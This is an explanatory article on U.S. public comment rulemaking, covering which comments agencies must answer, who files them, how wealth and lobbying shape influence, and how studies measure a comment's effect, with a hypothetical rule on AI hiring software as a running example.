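# Public comment on AI rules: who takes part, whose comments count, and what language models change

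## What is a public comment process, and what must an agency do with the comments?

In a public comment process, more generally called a consultation, a government body publishes a plan, or a question it wants help with, and lets anyone reply in writing before it decides. The best-known kind in the United States is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, considers them and then issues a final rule. Congress passes laws in broad terms, and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write rules, which are binding regulations that spell out what companies and people have to do.

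Americans use the procedure often. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset for testing language models on rulemaking, links 42.3 million comments to 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Most federal agencies publish comments online, which makes them easy to study, so most research measuring public comment is about the United States. Agencies in other countries have different duties when they consult the public, so the findings may not apply there.

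### One rule, from draft to courtroom

The basic steps come from the rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the U.S. Code's *Sec. 553* (2023). For example, suppose Congress has told the Department of Labor to stop unfair automated hiring. The Department wants to require yearly testing of any AI software that employers use to reject job applicants. Employers would have to run the tests and report whether the software rejects some groups more often than others.

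Agencies start work on a rule long before the public sees it. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes the process at the EPA, which is broadly similar at other agencies. A working group from across the agency drafts the rule, usually over two to three years for a major rule, and talks to interest groups during that time. Agency lawyers and the White House budget office then check the draft. A Department that has spent two years on annual testing has mostly made up its mind about it, which is probably one reason final rules seldom depart far from the proposal.

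The Department then publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must state the Department's legal authority and give either the substance of the rule or a description of the issues. Since 2023, it must also point readers to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. The Department opens a docket, the public file of the proceeding, on Regulations.gov and puts the proposal and its supporting studies there.

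People then typically have 30 to 90 days to write. The APA sets no minimum comment period; its 30-day requirement applies to the time between publishing a final rule and putting it into force. "Interested persons" may send in "written data, views, or arguments". A software vendor's test results are data, a rejected applicant's statement that no machine should decide who gets a job is a view, and a law firm's claim that Congress never gave the Department this power is an argument. All three belong in the docket, though they do not get equal treatment later.

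When the comment period closes, staff or outside contractors sort the comments. They group form letters and split long comments by topic, so that the pages of a trade association's letter about testing costs go to an economist and the pages about legal authority go to a lawyer. Contractors know the rule less well than the people who drafted it, and Gehrke and Paz note that contractors occasionally misread a comment or match it to the wrong part of the rule. The specialists then decide whether each point calls for a change. If the changes together produce a rule the public could not have anticipated, the Department has to open a new comment period.

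Finally, the Department publishes the rule with what the APA calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This statement is now rarely concise. It has grown into the preamble, where the agency explains the rule and answers the main comments. The EPA generally also adds a separate document of responses to the docket. The preamble isn't legally binding, but its most important reader may be a judge, because an employer who objects to the rule can sue. The court will then decide whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means deciding whether the Department acted reasonably and gave a reasonable explanation. A judge may not substitute her own policy for the Department's, but she can set the rule aside if the explanation is inadequate.

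### Which comments need an answer

The APA requires an agency to consider "the relevant matter presented" and then explain its rule. Its text does not require the agency to reply to comments, but courts inferred a duty to reply from those two requirements. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, relies on that statement in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021).

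There is no authoritative definition of "significant". According to Gehrke and Paz, the EPA has largely applied the word to comments that are on topic and bring new data, or a specific and reasoned argument for or against some part of the rule. In the hiring example, suppose a payroll company comments that the annual test is useless for small firms because, with twenty men and twenty women applying, one extra rejection changes a group's rate by five percentage points. The Department has to respond to that argument, and might exempt small employers, let them pool their data, or explain why the test is still worth running. If somebody else writes "AI hiring is a scam, ban it", the Department can note its disagreement without responding further.

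Harder cases fall in between. An applicant whom the same software has rejected two hundred times, and who describes exactly what happened, can give the Department information that no vendor will. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, argue that courts generally fault agencies only for ignoring technical arguments and arguments about how to balance competing interests. On their account, an agency risks little by ignoring a personal story. The two cases they cite for this date from 1977 and 1983, and neither was decided on personal testimony, so the claim looks more like a description of how judges tend to behave than settled doctrine. It does fit with how agencies read comments. The EPA's lawyers check them for signs of a coming lawsuit, and organisations that can afford to sue write long comments partly to prepare for one.

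### What an unanswered comment cost the EPA

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) is the clearest recent example of the risk. In 2022 the EPA proposed a single federal plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The plan would bind 23 states whose own plans the agency intended to reject. The EPA set one level of spending for polluters in all the states, based on the point at which spending more upwind would do little more to clean the air downwind.

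Many commenters thought the EPA's rejections of the state plans were unlawful. Commenters warned that if courts agreed, some states would drop out of the federal plan and the point of diminishing returns might change. One group, the Air Stewardship Coalition, wrote that the agency would need "to conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution".

As a partial response, the EPA's 2023 final rule included a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states were left. The agency did not explain why the same controls would still be worth their cost with fewer states. Courts then blocked one rejection after another, until the plan could no longer cover 12 of the original 23 states. Those 12 had produced over 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had planned to address.

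On 27 June 2024 the Court voted 5–4 to stop the EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had sued, until their case ended. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the added clause showed the agency had known about the objection, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". Although the commenters had put the point less precisely than the lawyers did later, the majority found that the EPA had fair notice of it. The agency published a fuller explanation after the Court heard argument, but the majority did not consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the record as it stood when the rule came out.

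This was a temporary order, based on a prediction that the challengers would probably win. Justice Barrett and three colleagues predicted the opposite, because they doubted that the comments had really raised the point and the EPA's method did not seem to them to depend on the number of states. Although the case arose under the Clean Air Act, which has its own provisions on court review, the "arbitrary or capricious" test is the same one that the APA applies to other agencies, so the lesson should hold for a rule about AI. For example, the Department of Labor might base a cost estimate on the assumption that each vendor will test its hiring software once and split the bill among its customers. A commenter might reply that most employers customise the software, so each would need its own test. If the preamble answered only that fair hiring is important, the Department would repeat the EPA's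 mistake of leaving the objection unanswered.

### Why comments are not votes

An agency has to consider the arguments commenters make, and fifty thousand letters making the same argument count as one argument. The Department could lawfully adopt its testing rule even if nine in ten commenters opposed it, provided it answered their arguments, but it could still lose in court for failing to answer a point that only one person raised. The totals would be a poor measure of public opinion anyway, because people choose whether to comment.

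Comments are not legally votes, but not everyone knows or accepts this. In a statement attached to the ACUS document, Randolph May, a senior fellow there, endorsed a colleague's warning against the "mistaken public belief" that rulemaking is a plebiscite. ACUS declined to settle what weight, if any, the number of comments should have. Numbers can still influence officials. Gehrke and Paz note that the EPA's leaders may consider the political implications of a rule that has attracted substantial public interest.

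Large numbers do cause trouble of another kind, and people often run three separate problems together when they talk about it. ACUS keeps them apart, and the hiring docket can supply an example of each on its own:

- Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often with identical wording because an organisation supplied the text. Thirty thousand members of a trade union each send the union's letter, under their own names, because they agree with it. Union staff wrote the letter without software, and every signature is real.
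- A computer-generated comment is one whose substance came from software. A recruiter who writes English badly tells a language model what she thinks, checks the result and files it as her own. There is only one such letter, and she stands behind it.
- A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit or approve it. A lobbyist types a single letter himself and signs it with the name of a real shop owner who has never heard of the rule.

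A single campaign can combine mass comments, comments signed with someone else's name, and computer-generated comments, but the law treats each differently. Mass comments are lawful, and ACUS says it does not regard wide participation as a problem. Signing someone else's name can be a crime under state or federal law. The law on computer-generated comments is unsettled, because the APA gives the right to comment to "interested persons". The recruiter is plainly one, whatever tool she used, but a program that files letters without anyone directing it is much harder to fit under that term. Even then, a sound objection to the testing rule may be "relevant matter", and an agency that ignored it because of its source would be taking a risk.

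### When an agency owes no answer

An agency's duty to answer comments applies to proposed rules, but with broad exceptions. The U.S. Code exempts rules on military and foreign affairs and on the government's own staff, property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, although other statutes can still require comment on them. An agency can also skip the comment procedure for good cause, for instance when a delay would harm the public. The duty also does not cover two common types of document, the request for information (RFI), in which an agency asks for comment without proposing a rule, and the policy statement, in which an agency announces how it intends to use powers it already has.

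| Under section 553 | Proposed rule | RFI | Policy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency invite comment? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No, it asks because it wants to | No |
| Must it answer significant comments? | Yes | No | No, even if it invited them |
| Does the result bind the public? | Yes, once the rule is final | No | No |
| What can an ignored commenter do? | Challenge the final rule in court | Raise the point again if a proposed rule follows | Contest the policy if the agency applies it to them |

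If an agency treats an exempt policy statement as binding, a court can decide that the statement was a rule all along and that the agency skipped the required steps.

British and European consultations fall somewhere between US rulemaking and an RFI. The UK has no general statute on consultation, so judges apply tests from a 1985 case, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*: the public body must consult while it can still change its mind, give people enough reasons and time to respond sensibly, and conscientiously take the responses into account. Officials must therefore think about the responses, but they don't have to answer each serious point. In the European Union, Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult widely, and the Commission's guidelines call for a published summary of the replies. A court would be unlikely to strike down an EU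 law because the Commission had left a comment unanswered.

The American distinction matters a lot for AI because much federal AI policy has taken the lighter forms. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments. It includes only dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report, but many of the proposed rules and RFIs among them had not led to a regulation. The paper does not count RFIs and proposed rules separately, so it does not show what share of AI policy came about through RFIs. Presidents have also set AI policy by executive order, and the APA does not require them to ask for comments.

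The lighter forms avoid two or three years of drafting, which is a very long time in AI, and an RFI can reach people before the agency has settled on a plan, when a good comment might have the most influence. But the agency can then publish a white paper that ignores the best objection it received, and the person who made the objection has no rule to challenge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress in December 2026 that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. None is law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. If such a regulator wrote binding rules, it would have to respond to commenters unless Congress gave it a different procedure.

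## Who files comments, and how much does money matter?

Most proposed rules draw few comments, mainly from the businesses they would regulate. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, issued from 1994 to 2009, each covering a single industry. The average rule drew 39 comments. Companies and trade associations commented on all 90 rules and, on average, sent 81 percent of the comments. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half and sent 4 percent. Air-toxics rules are very technical, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business sent 57 percent of the comments in a sample of 40 rules from four agencies.

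A few dockets are vastly larger, with many thousands or even millions of comments, and they raise the average in the *DOCKET* dataset to about 2,500 per proposed rule. Individuals can submit nearly all the comments in such a docket. Holm and Goodwin collected all 88,925 comments on five federal climate and energy proposals, on subjects from gas pipelines to washing machines. In an earlier report on the same proposals, they put the share from individuals at 98 percent. Most of these people had sent form letters based on fewer than ten templates.

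Members of the public send a great many letters about a handful of rules and very few about the rest. Agencies treat identical letters as one argument, so business has more influence than you would expect from the letter totals.

### Do richer organisations comment more?

To find out whether wealth itself affects who comments, researchers have to compare rich and poor organisations of the same kind, since businesses might comment more than charities just because rules cost them money. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues made this comparison in a draft paper, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), using comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation after the banking crisis. They gathered 264,709 comments from 239 dockets at seven agencies. After setting aside comments from individuals, they matched the names of commenters against databases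 of nearly 500,000 banks, credit unions, listed companies and non-profits. They linked 52,672 comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure, and could also see which similar organisations had not commented.

In every group, the organisations that commented were richer:

| Kind of organisation | Average assets if it commented | Average assets if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | $98 million | $9 million |
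| Credit unions | $675 million | $183 million |
| Industry associations | $9 million | $2 million |

On average, banks that commented had over three times the assets of banks that did not. Among listed companies, the median commenter had about twice the market value (the total price of a company's shares) of the median non-commenter.

Few organisations of any kind commented on the Dodd-Frank rules. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of other non-profits. The last figure is not very surprising, since many non-profits do work that has little to do with banking rules. Comparing banks of the same size is more informative. In the researchers' model, a commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets has a 29 percent chance of commenting, while a non-profit savings association of that size, which mainly makes home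 loans, has a 12 percent chance. The pursuit of profit therefore seems to affect whether an organisation comments, as does wealth.

The effect of wealth can also be modest. A listed company worth $1 trillion was only about twice as likely to comment as one worth $1 billion (about 14 percent compared with 7 percent). The biggest differences were between organisations with a few million dollars, which may not employ anyone to follow regulation, and those with a hundred million.

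Most organisations that commented did so on only a few rules. Carpenter and colleagues found that the busiest tenth of commenters were generally richer than the rest, but the difference was statistically significant only for industry associations and listed companies. The evidence that wealth leads organisations to comment repeatedly is therefore weaker than the evidence that it leads them to comment at all.

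### Do richer organisations get more of what they ask for?

Carpenter and colleagues measured success by looking for wording that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. They counted only matches of ten words or more, because shorter ones often occur by chance. Suppose a software vendor writes to the Department of Labor that "an employer that customises the software must test its own version". If those eleven words appear in the final hiring rule but not in the proposal, the vendor scores eleven.

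They also measured how sophisticated each comment was, meaning how much it relied on law, data or technical detail. One measure counted terms from a finance and banking dictionary, and another counted citations of laws and court cases. Comments from richer banks and listed companies used more technical language and shared more text with the final rules. For non-profits, the link between wealth and success was less clear. Across all organisations, ten more technical terms in a comment went with about one more word matching the final rule, and each additional legal citation went with about fourteen more.

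The highest score went to a 71-page filing that the law firm White & Case prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce and several companies. The filing responded to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal on rewards for whistleblowers who report financial crime. It included a marked-up copy of the proposal, and the SEC adopted several of the suggested edits. In its preamble, the SEC cited 34 of the 39 trade associations that had commented in the same docket, but only 13 of the 136 citizens.

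A group can also produce a filing like that without much money. The next highest scores went to Occupy the SEC, which grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests and wrote comments of more than 300 pages on limits to banks' investments. It asked regulators to close a loophole by covering bank employees' own investments, and the final rule did so. Occupy the SEC was unusually determined and is only one example, but its success suggests that agencies respond to expertise even when no large company is paying for it.

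A comment can get a high success score without having changed the rule. The score includes text in the preamble, where an agency may repeat an argument in order to reject it. The commenter and the agency may also have copied the same sentence from a statute. Carpenter and colleagues read the highest-scoring comments and found real policy changes behind them, though those were the cases where they were most likely to find some. Some of the link between sophistication and success could also come from length alone, because a long comment has more room both for technical terms and for phrases that might match the rule. The count of technical terms included attachments, and one bank's four-page comment had 112 pages of them, 105 of which were the agency's own proposal.

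Earlier research on the SEC's rules is also mixed. Pamela Ban and Hye Young You found in 2019 that organisations which spent more on lobbying were more likely to be named in the preamble. A year later Steven Rashin, one of Carpenter's co-authors, found no link between a commenter's resources and the changes it secured.

### How much of the advantage is skill?

Wealth could help a company succeed by letting it hire lobbyists, pay experts to write a better comment, or donate to politicians who pressure the agency. Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third.

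They first estimated how much more technical a company's comments become as it gets richer, then how much more successful technical comments are when wealth is held constant. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between wealth and success that comes through technical skill. In their regressions, each extra $1 billion of market value went with about 6.7 more technical terms, and each extra term went with about 0.11 more words in the final rule that matched the comment. On those figures, a company worth $101 billion would use about 670 more technical terms than one worth $1 billion, and the final rule would contain about 73 more of its words as a result.

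That route accounted for nearly all of the link between wealth and success. Legal citations, which the researchers tested separately, also accounted for a large share, but the two overlap and can't be added together. Campaign donations and reported lobbying spending explained very little.

The analysis does not prove that skill causes success. It covers only listed companies and uses 237 observations. It also assumes that wealth causes success and that no hidden factor affects both the comment and the outcome, and the researchers doubt both assumptions. For example, a company that could lose a lot of money from a rule will probably pay for a more technical comment, but it will also call officials and send them data. If the calls changed the rule, the analysis would still attribute the change to the comment. The result is a reason to test whether free expert help would give poorer groups more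 influence, but it doesn't show how much more.

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether wealthy organisations might also do well because they represent more people. They looked at non-profits, using the number of volunteers as a measure of active membership. Non-profits with more volunteers were no more likely to comment and had no more success when they did. But the number of volunteers is a rough measure of membership, since a union can have a million members and few volunteers.

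### Who reaches the agency before the proposal?

Agencies talk to outsiders while they draft a rule, and federal law generally doesn't require them to record those conversations. When the Federal Reserve was writing its limits on debit card fees, its officials had several individual meetings with large banks such as Bank of America and JP Morgan but, according to Carpenter and colleagues, none with a small bank. Congress had exempted small banks from the limits, but these banks feared that lower fees at large banks would drag down their own. Their trade association asked the Fed to make card networks keep a separate rate for them, and the Fed did not. The Fed may have had good reasons, but the small banks had less chance to change its mind.

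Wagner and colleagues used the EPA's unusually detailed logs for its air-toxics rules to count contacts before each proposal. On average, the agency had 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. The EPA's formal requests for technical information led to another 86 exchanges with companies per rule. The logs are incomplete, but conversations with former EPA staff suggested that the agency recorded contacts regardless of who made them.

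The EPA had good reasons to talk to industry. It had to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants, and the companies that ran those plants knew what their equipment could do. But a company that provides the facts can also draft the rule itself. An executive told Cary Coglianese, another scholar of the EPA, about spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, including a preamble, and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started work. In a 2010 article, Wagner used the term "information capture" for the danger that a company gains control over a regulator by supplying so much information, at such a technical level, that others can't match it.

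Early contacts matter more because an agency can't change a proposal much without a new comment period, so late commenters mostly argue about details. Industry also did well at the comment stage. The EPA made an average of 13 significant changes to each air-toxics proposal after the comments came in, and 83 percent of those changes weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

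These last figures need some caution. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about changes that strengthened a rule, and their method could not distinguish large changes from small ones. The EPA may also have proposed stricter limits than it expected to keep, in which case it planned some of the weakening.

Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73 percent of these rules after it missed deadlines set by Congress, and Wagner and colleagues believe that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits. A deadline case is cheap and usually succeeds, because the group only has to show that the date has passed. But a court order leaves the agency in a hurry, which makes it depend even more on the companies that have the data. The groups may have got their rules sooner but with less influence over what the rules said.

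Industry does not dominate early contacts everywhere. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Yackee studied 19 transport rules that had each begun with an advance notice, which invites comment before the agency drafts a proposal. She surveyed 133 people and organisations that had responded to one of these notices. About 39 percent of those who replied to the question had also spoken or written privately to officials. Of those who had, 39 percent were government bodies, mostly state transport departments, 31 percent were businesses, and the other 31 percent included charities, academics and unions. Businesses also rated their private contacts as less influential than the other groups rated theirs.

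Yackee then checked whether each rule had moved in the direction the commenter wanted, towards more regulation or less. In her model, the chance of this was 58 percent for those who had only commented and 82 percent for those who had also contacted the agency privately. Those who made contact were also more likely to have given the agency data or suggested wording, which may be why the contact helped. However, well-connected groups may do better for other reasons, and the study measured only the general direction of a rule. Most rules have no advance notice, and agencies may issue one when they want outside help. An RFI on AI is probably closer to these transport cases than to the air-toxics rules, since it also invites comment before there is a draft.

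### Lawyers who do not register as lobbyists

Public records omit much of the work of influencing agencies. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to register and report, but it exempts comment letters, replies to Federal Register notices and many other dealings with agencies. A lawyer can do all of this exempt work for a client without it legally counting as lobbying.

Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, searched agencies' meeting logs, staff databases and LinkedIn profiles for lawyers who worked to influence Dodd-Frank rules without registering as lobbyists. They estimate that these unregistered advocates plausibly outnumbered the registered lobbyists by more than three to two. They roughly calculate that spending on this work was several times the reported spending on lobbying. Both figures are uncertain because nobody files reports on this work.

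Libgober and Carpenter's main example is Rodgin Cohen, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell who advised many of the largest US banks. Cohen registered as a lobbyist in at least six years between 1998 and 2004, but not afterwards. From 2010 to 2012, the Federal Reserve's logs list him at 19 meetings with its staff. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary at the time, wrote in his memoir that Cohen often called him on behalf of struggling banks. Geithner also wrote that he later tried to have Cohen appointed as his deputy. Libgober and Carpenter presume that Cohen followed the law, which is why they think the official figures are such a poor guide.

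These findings make the mediation analysis harder to interpret. Reported lobbying spending explained little of rich companies' success, but the reports leave out lawyers like Cohen. The firm that writes a company's technical comment may also be meeting the officials who will read it, so some of the apparent effect of a well-written comment could come from those meetings.

### What keeps other people out

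The first obstacle to commenting is finding out that a rule exists. Few people read the Federal Register unless it is part of their job. Over 19 years, major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air-toxics rules, and about 60 percent of that coverage appeared after the comment period had closed. But companies often learned of a rule years ahead because the EPA wrote to ask for their data. People who don't speak English as a first language may find it even harder to learn of a proposal in time.

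Would-be commenters also have to understand the proposal, which can run to hundreds of pages and rest on assumptions that are clear only to those who discussed it with the agency beforehand. Even expert charities can work through only a few. Wagner and colleagues found that industry and state governments sent more comments on rules that would cost the economy over $100 million a year, but public-interest groups did not, possibly because they were already doing as much as they could.

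Finally, commenters have to write something the agency can use. Holm and Goodwin searched their 88,925 comments for technical terms, such as terms about energy prices or the burden of compliance. Large organisations on both sides, including the Sierra Club and the American Gas Association, covered many topics in detail. Smaller local and religious groups tended to stick to one issue and sign joint letters. Individuals mostly mentioned climate change in general terms, in words written by someone else.

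Form letters make commenting easy, but they can also hide what a commenter knows. One retired commuter wrote to the Department of Transportation about cycling to work for over 40 years in five metropolitan areas, and how drivers had made it harder since the pandemic. The rest of the letter was a campaign's standard text about emissions. A transport planner could learn something from the personal first paragraph, but someone sorting thousands of near-copies might easily miss it.

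Holm and Goodwin chose their five rules for variety, so the results may not hold for other rules. Their word counts show which topics a comment mentions but are a poor measure of how good its arguments are. Both work at the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for wider participation in rulemaking. But other evidence suggests that community groups do badly even when they write for themselves. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which uses a random sample of 182 rulemakings, reports that tribal governments and local groups fighting pollution were among those least likely to get the changes they wanted. Rules were more likely to change when public-interest law organisations raised the same kind of concern. Legal skill may explain this, but these organisations may also choose the cases they expect to win.

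All of these findings come from the United States, where the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to send long legal comments. That incentive is probably weaker in Britain and the European Union, but people there still have to hear about a proposal and make sense of it. Hearing about a proposal may be harder for people affected by AI than for people affected by pollution. Software vendors will know at once that the Department of Labor's hiring rule concerns them, and they already have the test results the department will want, but a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision.

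## Which comments change a rule?

Suppose a payroll company asks the Department of Labor to exempt employers with fewer than fifty staff from its test of hiring software, and the final rule exempts them. The comment may have persuaded the Department, but the Department might already have planned the exemption, or the White House budget office might have asked for it. The Department might even have left the exemption out of the proposal on purpose, so that it had something to concede. Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University raises this possibility, which he calls "over-proposing", in *When Will They Listen?* The docket could look the same in all of these cases.

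The opposite mistake is also possible. If a union's comment persuaded the Department not to weaken the test, the text would stay the same and the union would seem to have achieved nothing.

Researchers try to get around this in several ways, and some of their disagreement about who has influence comes from measuring different things:

| Measure | What researchers check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
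| Citation | Whether the agency mentions the comment when it explains the rule | Agencies often mention a comment in order to reject it |
| Agreement | Whether the outcome matches what the commenter wanted | The agency may have wanted the same thing all along |
| Uptake | Whether the comment's wording or request appears in the final rule | Someone else may have suggested it too, perhaps in a meeting |
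| Causal influence | Whether the rule would have been different without the comment | Nobody can see the rule the agency would otherwise have written |

Public documents are enough to measure citation, agreement and uptake. Measuring causal influence would take something like an experiment, but an agency writes each rule only once, so there is no version written without a given comment to compare it with.

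Nearly all of this research is American, and very little of it is about AI. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments on AI had influenced regulators, because many of the proposals and RFIs they studied had not led to a regulation.

### Citation without change

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) compares agencies' citations to comments with changes to the rules, covering 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

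The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often agencies reject commenters' requests, because some of the comments may have supported the proposal as written. But the finding is a good reason not to count a mention in the preamble as a success.

Shapiro looked at 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, from seven agencies and identified 708 separate issues that commenters raised. Comments about a rule's legal basis got the longest responses, but agencies agreed with only 14 percent of them. An agency that admits that it has no power to issue a rule would have to withdraw it, so the agency has a strong reason to write a long rebuttal instead.

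Ban and You found that money helped at the SEC, while Rashin found that it did not. The gap between citation and change may also explain this difference, because Ban and You counted mentions in the preamble and Rashin looked at changes to the rules. Both could be right if a rich organisation can pay for a letter that the SEC has to answer, but can't make the SEC agree with it.

### Does business have more influence than everyone else?

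Two early studies found little evidence that taking part in public comment gave industry disproportionate influence, according to Tran and colleagues' summary. They were Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) and a 2002 study of the SEC by David Nixon, Robert Howard and Jeff DeWitt.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while others did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Agencies may give way more easily when nobody argues the other side, or they may have the least reason to resist on rules that only businesses care about.

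These studies reach different results partly because their samples are small. Agencies issue thousands of rules, and a few dozen from one set of agencies may not resemble a few dozen from another.

They also make different comparisons. The Yackees compared businesses with everyone else, but Rashin asked whether commenters with more resources did better than those with fewer. Businesses could have an advantage as a group even if the biggest company does no better than a mid-sized one. Carpenter and colleagues did find an advantage for richer organisations, but their score included wording that appeared only in the preamble.

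Every study that starts from the proposed rule has another problem. If the proposal already gives an industry most of what it wants, the industry has little left to ask for, and its comments will seem to have changed very little. An industry that lost badly in the proposal has much more room to gain.

More recent studies of particular advantages also have mixed results. *Comments that Count*, a study of SEC rules on corporate governance, reports that listed companies mostly wrote in favour of management and that the SEC was more likely to cite their letters in final rules. It also links their letters to material changes in those rules.

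But Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, found no evidence that groups did especially well when they employed former agency staff as lobbyists, though they had expected it. They used plagiarism-detection software on about 2,000 comments from 2000 to 2016 to measure how much of each comment's language appeared in the final rule. Their data covers only registered lobbyists, so it would leave out the unregistered lawyers whom Libgober and Carpenter described.

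### Firms and small investors at the SEC

Research on the SEC suggests that companies gain most of their advantage before the comment period opens. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, 2026) summarises research on more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to extract the specific questions the SEC asked the public in its proposals and match them with the answers in each letter, which gave about 395,000 positions. They then checked whether each position agreed with the SEC's draft and whether it agreed with the SEC's final decision.

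Firms agreed with the draft 64 percent of the time, while retail investors (members of the public who invest their own money) agreed 39 percent of the time. Comment letters can't have caused that gap, because the SEC had written the draft before the letters arrived.

Meetings with SEC officials might have influenced the draft rule. About 15 percent of firms' responses came from firms that had met officials, compared with 1 percent for retail investors. Firms that had met them were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft, but the SEC may also have preferred to meet firms that shared its views.

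The gap looks different once the SEC has decided what to keep. The next table compares each group with the average person answering the same question:

| Agreement with | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC's draft | 7.9 points higher | 7.1 points lower |
| The outcome, where the SEC adopted the provision | 1.2 points higher | Slightly lower |
| The outcome, where the SEC dropped the provision | 8.8 points lower | About 7 points higher |

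Downing and colleagues think retail investors can help stop a provision but seldom shape one. Rewriting a proposal is slow and legally risky, so when people object strongly, the SEC may find it easier to drop the provision.

That may be right, but the bottom row has a simpler possible explanation. Retail investors oppose drafts more often than other people do. A group that usually opposes drafts will usually agree when the SEC drops one, even if nobody at the SEC reads its letters. The figures fit this explanation well, since retail investors are about 7 points less likely than average to agree with a draft and about 7 points more likely to agree with a decision to drop it.

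Other results make a retail veto look doubtful. When most firms took one side of a question and most retail investors took the other, the retail investors' view was 4.4 points less likely to match the outcome. When the researchers considered all the groups' support together, support from retail investors no longer predicted whether the SEC would adopt a provision, while support from firms, large investors and experts still did.

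The SEC cited the experts, who were mostly academics, auditors and lawyers, far more often than their agreement with the final rules would predict. It seems to have used their letters to explain its decisions even when it did not do what they had asked.

Downing and colleagues say they measured agreement, not cause. They also point out that an agency can have good reasons to side repeatedly with one group.

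### Whose words end up in the rule?

Alexander Spangher and colleagues, who built *DOCKET*, studied uptake across 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. Software first grouped near-identical comments so that a campaign would not outweigh the other comments. The researchers divided rules into provisions, which are single instructions such as "employers must test the software every year", and comments into claims, which are single points about an existing or possible provision. Language models extracted about 302,000 provisions from the proposed rules, 374,000 from the final rules and 13.6 million claims from the comments, along with about 95,000 agency responses.

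They then had to match claims to provisions. In the hiring example, the payroll company's claim that yearly tests are useless for small firms should link to the proposed testing requirement, to the paragraph where the Department answers the point, and to any exemption in the final rule. There were far too many possible pairs for a large model to read, so software first picked out pairs of passages with similar meanings. A small model trained for the task then scored those pairs, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, made the final decision on the plausible ones. The process linked about 18 percent of all comments to an agency response.

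The groups argued about very different things. Law firms made mostly legal arguments (67 percent), and industry wrote mostly about costs and other economic effects (63 percent). Labour unions wrote mainly about safety (39 percent) and economics (30 percent). Individuals wrote most about the environment (35 percent) and health (20 percent), and hardly ever about scientific methods or procedure.

Some of this is because the groups comment on different rules. Spangher and colleagues scored how differently each pair of groups distributed its arguments. The average score was 0.42 across different dockets but 0.18 within the same docket. They see the remaining difference as support for the theory of information capture, because companies and law firms concentrate on the arguments that agencies are obliged to address. That focus shows that these groups know what an agency has to deal with, but not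 that agencies then do what they ask.

The researchers looked at comments that the software had matched to a provision the agency changed or added. When an agency modified a provision, it took the wording of 10.8 percent of the matched comments directly into the rule and followed the substance of another 11.8 percent in its own words. For provisions new in the final rule, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

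These numbers cover only matched comments, so they don't measure the chance that a comment succeeds. If the payroll company asks for an exemption and the Department leaves the testing requirement unchanged, that failure is not in the 10.8 percent. In the dockets where the researchers could compare both versions, agencies kept about 80,000 provisions as they were and modified about 12,000. The share of all comments whose wording reaches a rule must therefore be much lower.

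The 26 percent for new provisions may also be inflated because the software matches each new provision with claims that resemble it, and those are the claims most likely to look like its source.

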